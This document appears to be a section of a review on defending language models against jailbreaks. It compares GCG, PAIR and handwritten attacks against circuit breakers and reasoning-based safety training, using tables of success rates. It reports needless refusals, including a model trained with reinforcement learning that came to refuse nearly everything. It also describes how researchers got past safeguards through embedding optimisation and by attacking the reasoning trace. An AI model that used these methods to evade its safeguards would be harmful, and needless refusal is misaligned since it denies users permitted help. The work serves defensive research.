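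*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), which traces how a model gets from recognising harm to refusing, offers a possible reason why refusal practice helps more against GCG. It finds that GCG prompts can still produce a strong internal refusal signal, while PAIR prompts often produce only partial recognition of harm and a partial refusal signal. This is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that a GCG suffix suppressed refusal, because they studied a suffix that worked, whereas GCG's low success rate in the newer paper means that many of its suffixes failed. If many GCG suffixes only just overcome refusal, slightly stronger refusal should stop them.

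### Circuit breakers

Another approach is to let the attack in and disrupt the answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that their activations change course when they begin to produce something harmful. They needed two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, often with the requests removed, and the other contains ordinary conversations and refusals that should stay as they are. For harmful text, the loss is

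rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of the old and new activations)

If the original model's activation on a harmful answer is (3, 4) and training moves it to (4, −3), the two are at right angles and the loss is zero. For ordinary text, a second loss penalizes the distance between the old and new activations. When someone gets past the refusal, the model usually stops making sense or changes its answer.

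The training uses no attack prompts. The table gives success rates for two models before and after.

| Attack | Mistral 7B: before | Mistral 7B: after | Llama 3 8B: before | Llama 3 8B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Human-written prompts | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Harmful opening written into the reply | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |

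Success rates fell sharply for both kinds of attack, but we can't infer from this that they share a cause. Zou, Phan and colleagues explain that the method works on the internal state behind a harmful answer, which doesn't depend on the attack that led to it. The method could therefore reduce both kinds even if they succeed for different reasons.

PAIR kept more of its effect than GCG on both models. Some of its rewritten requests may produce answers that are too mild to set off the circuit breaker but that the judge still rates as harmful. The answers may also differ from those in the training set. When the researchers trained separate models on single categories of harm, the models were best protected against categories close to their training data.

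Circuit breakers don't fully protect against gibberish either. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, trained a model to generate gibberish suffixes and used it to get past circuit breakers on Llama 2 7B for 10 of 520 requests. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100 percent success by optimising the numerical vectors that represent the prompt. Zou's version of that attack had succeeded 9.6 percent of the time on Llama 3 and 15.7 percent on Mistral. Schwinn's result shows that the training had hidden the model's ability to produce harmful answers without removing it. It doesn't mean that a typed prompt would do the same, because someone typing text can't set these vectors freely.

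The increase in needless refusals depends on which prompts researchers use to measure it. On real user requests, Zou's circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.0 to 3.4 percent on Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 percent on Llama 3. Zou and colleagues had also trained the models to keep their activations the same on XSTest, a collection of safe questions that contain alarming words. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) retrained both models without XSTest, and the retrained Mistral often responded to its questions with gibberish.

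### Reasoning before answering

Developers can also train the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. OpenAI researchers introduced deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to identify the relevant safety policy and reason about it before it replies. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a common way to teach this to a weaker model. A strong reasoning model receives a request together with the written policies and produces its reasoning and an answer, and the weaker model trains on those examples. *STAR-1* (2025) provides an open version with about a thousand examples and a written policy for each of eight categories of harm. Each policy states its aim and the rules for responding.

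If this works as intended, it should help most where a model understands the request but has learned to refuse only certain forms of it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) makes the related prediction that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If so, extra reasoning should weaken readable attacks more than gibberish ones.

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, report results for readable and gibberish prompts separately. In their method, the model marks each step of its reasoning as safe, unsafe or in need of another look, without using a written policy. They tested six open models with attacks made for other models. The table averages their results and includes a defence that leaves the model unchanged and uses an external classifier, Llama Guard, to check the prompt and shortened versions of it.

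| Attack | No defence | Trained to reason about safety | External classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 61% | 1% | 21% |
| PAIR | 52% | 3% | 24% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 71% | 12% | 22% |

GCG's success rate fell furthest and the handwritten jailbreaks held up best, so the reasoning didn't help more against readable attacks than against gibberish ones. The handwritten jailbreaks did especially well on Vicuna 7B, where they still succeeded 37 percent of the time. But nobody had optimised these GCG suffixes against the trained models, and such suffixes are fragile. On a second set of requests, PAIR and AutoDAN (Liu) succeeded around 10 percent of the time on average.

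The protection comes partly from the model refusing and partly from the system hiding any reasoning or answer that the model has marked unsafe. Without the marks, imitating careful reasoning did little to protect Vicuna 7B, which gave in to 82 percent of the handwritten jailbreaks, compared with 92 percent before any training.

With the method from Zhu, Yan and colleagues, the Qwen and Mistral models answered safe questions about as often as before, but the Llama and Vicuna models tended to refuse more of them. These results only partly support the researchers' claim that the method doesn't lead to needless refusals.

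### Where an attack meets the reasoning

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against the models they had trained, which is a harder test. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rewarding it for safe final answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. When they used only harmful requests, the model stopped reasoning and refused nearly everything, since a refusal always earned a good score. Mixing in harmless requests, including some that merely sounded dangerous, prevented this.

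For comparison, they trained a second model to imitate written examples of reasoning about the same requests. The success rates below are calculated from their figures. The PAIR rates cover only responses in which the model finished its reasoning properly, which were at least 95 percent of the total.

| Training | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 10% | 6% |
| Imitating examples of reasoning | 18% | 27% |

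A third model was trained with reinforcement learning but without reasoning. It resisted PAIR better than the imitating model did, but resisted GCG worse. All three models started from the same base and trained on the same requests, so this comparison is better controlled than the one between R2D2 and Llama 2, which showed the same pattern.

The reasoning model's advantage against GCG could come from its extra stage and from how the researchers scored its answers, rather than from better recognition of harm. Kim and colleagues aimed GCG at the start of the reasoning because searching for a suffix that would control the final answer took too much computation. Sometimes the attack did make the model write a harmful answer there. The model then ended its reasoning and wrote a second, safe answer. The judge scored only the second, although a user who can see the reasoning would already have the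 harmful text. A model that doesn't reason has no chance to write a second answer.

PAIR left the model's reasoning intact in almost every response, so it tested whether that reasoning led to the right decision. The model that had only imitated examples did badly against PAIR. A model can also notice that a request might be harmful and still answer it, as OpenAI's o1 models did with a past-tense request.

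Longer reasoning may also help against meaningless input. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested an attacker who could optimise vectors that match no real token, which makes them a more extreme kind of gibberish than any suffix. More thinking time helped the model on nearly every task, though attacks with enough of these vectors still worked well. The tasks were mostly mathematical, and the attacker tried, for example, to make the model give the right answer plus one. The results therefore show that reasoning can correct a disrupted calculation, but not that it would restore a refusal.

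### Results on newer models

Zhu, Yan and colleagues tested readable and gibberish prompts on two open reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 that had no special defence. In this rough comparison, which again used attacks made for other models, the two kinds had fairly close success rates.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 7% | 13% | 12% |
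| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 17% | 17% | 28% |

These rates are much lower than those on the six older or smaller models, but we can't attribute the whole difference to reasoning, because the models also differ in size and in their other training.

For the leading models of 2026, there is much better evidence on readable attacks than on gibberish. In Franco's tests of three Anthropic models, as with R2D2, the attacks that still worked were the ones that reworded the request. Some of the protection may have come from outside the models' own refusals, since some requests got no reply at all, and TAP did somewhat better when Franco excluded those requests.

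Outsiders can't run GCG directly on these models, and suffixes optimised on open models are a weak substitute, because a low success rate could mean either that the model is robust or only that the suffixes don't transfer to it. Gibberish still works against at least some recent models when the attacker has full access. The AI-written optimisers in *Claudini* broke GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B more often than earlier methods did. That model screens messages for safety, so an external classifier can have the same weakness as the chatbot it protects.

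Companies could settle much of this by running GCG and PAIR on their own models with full access. They would need to report the results with external filters on and off, and the share of harmless requests refused in each case.
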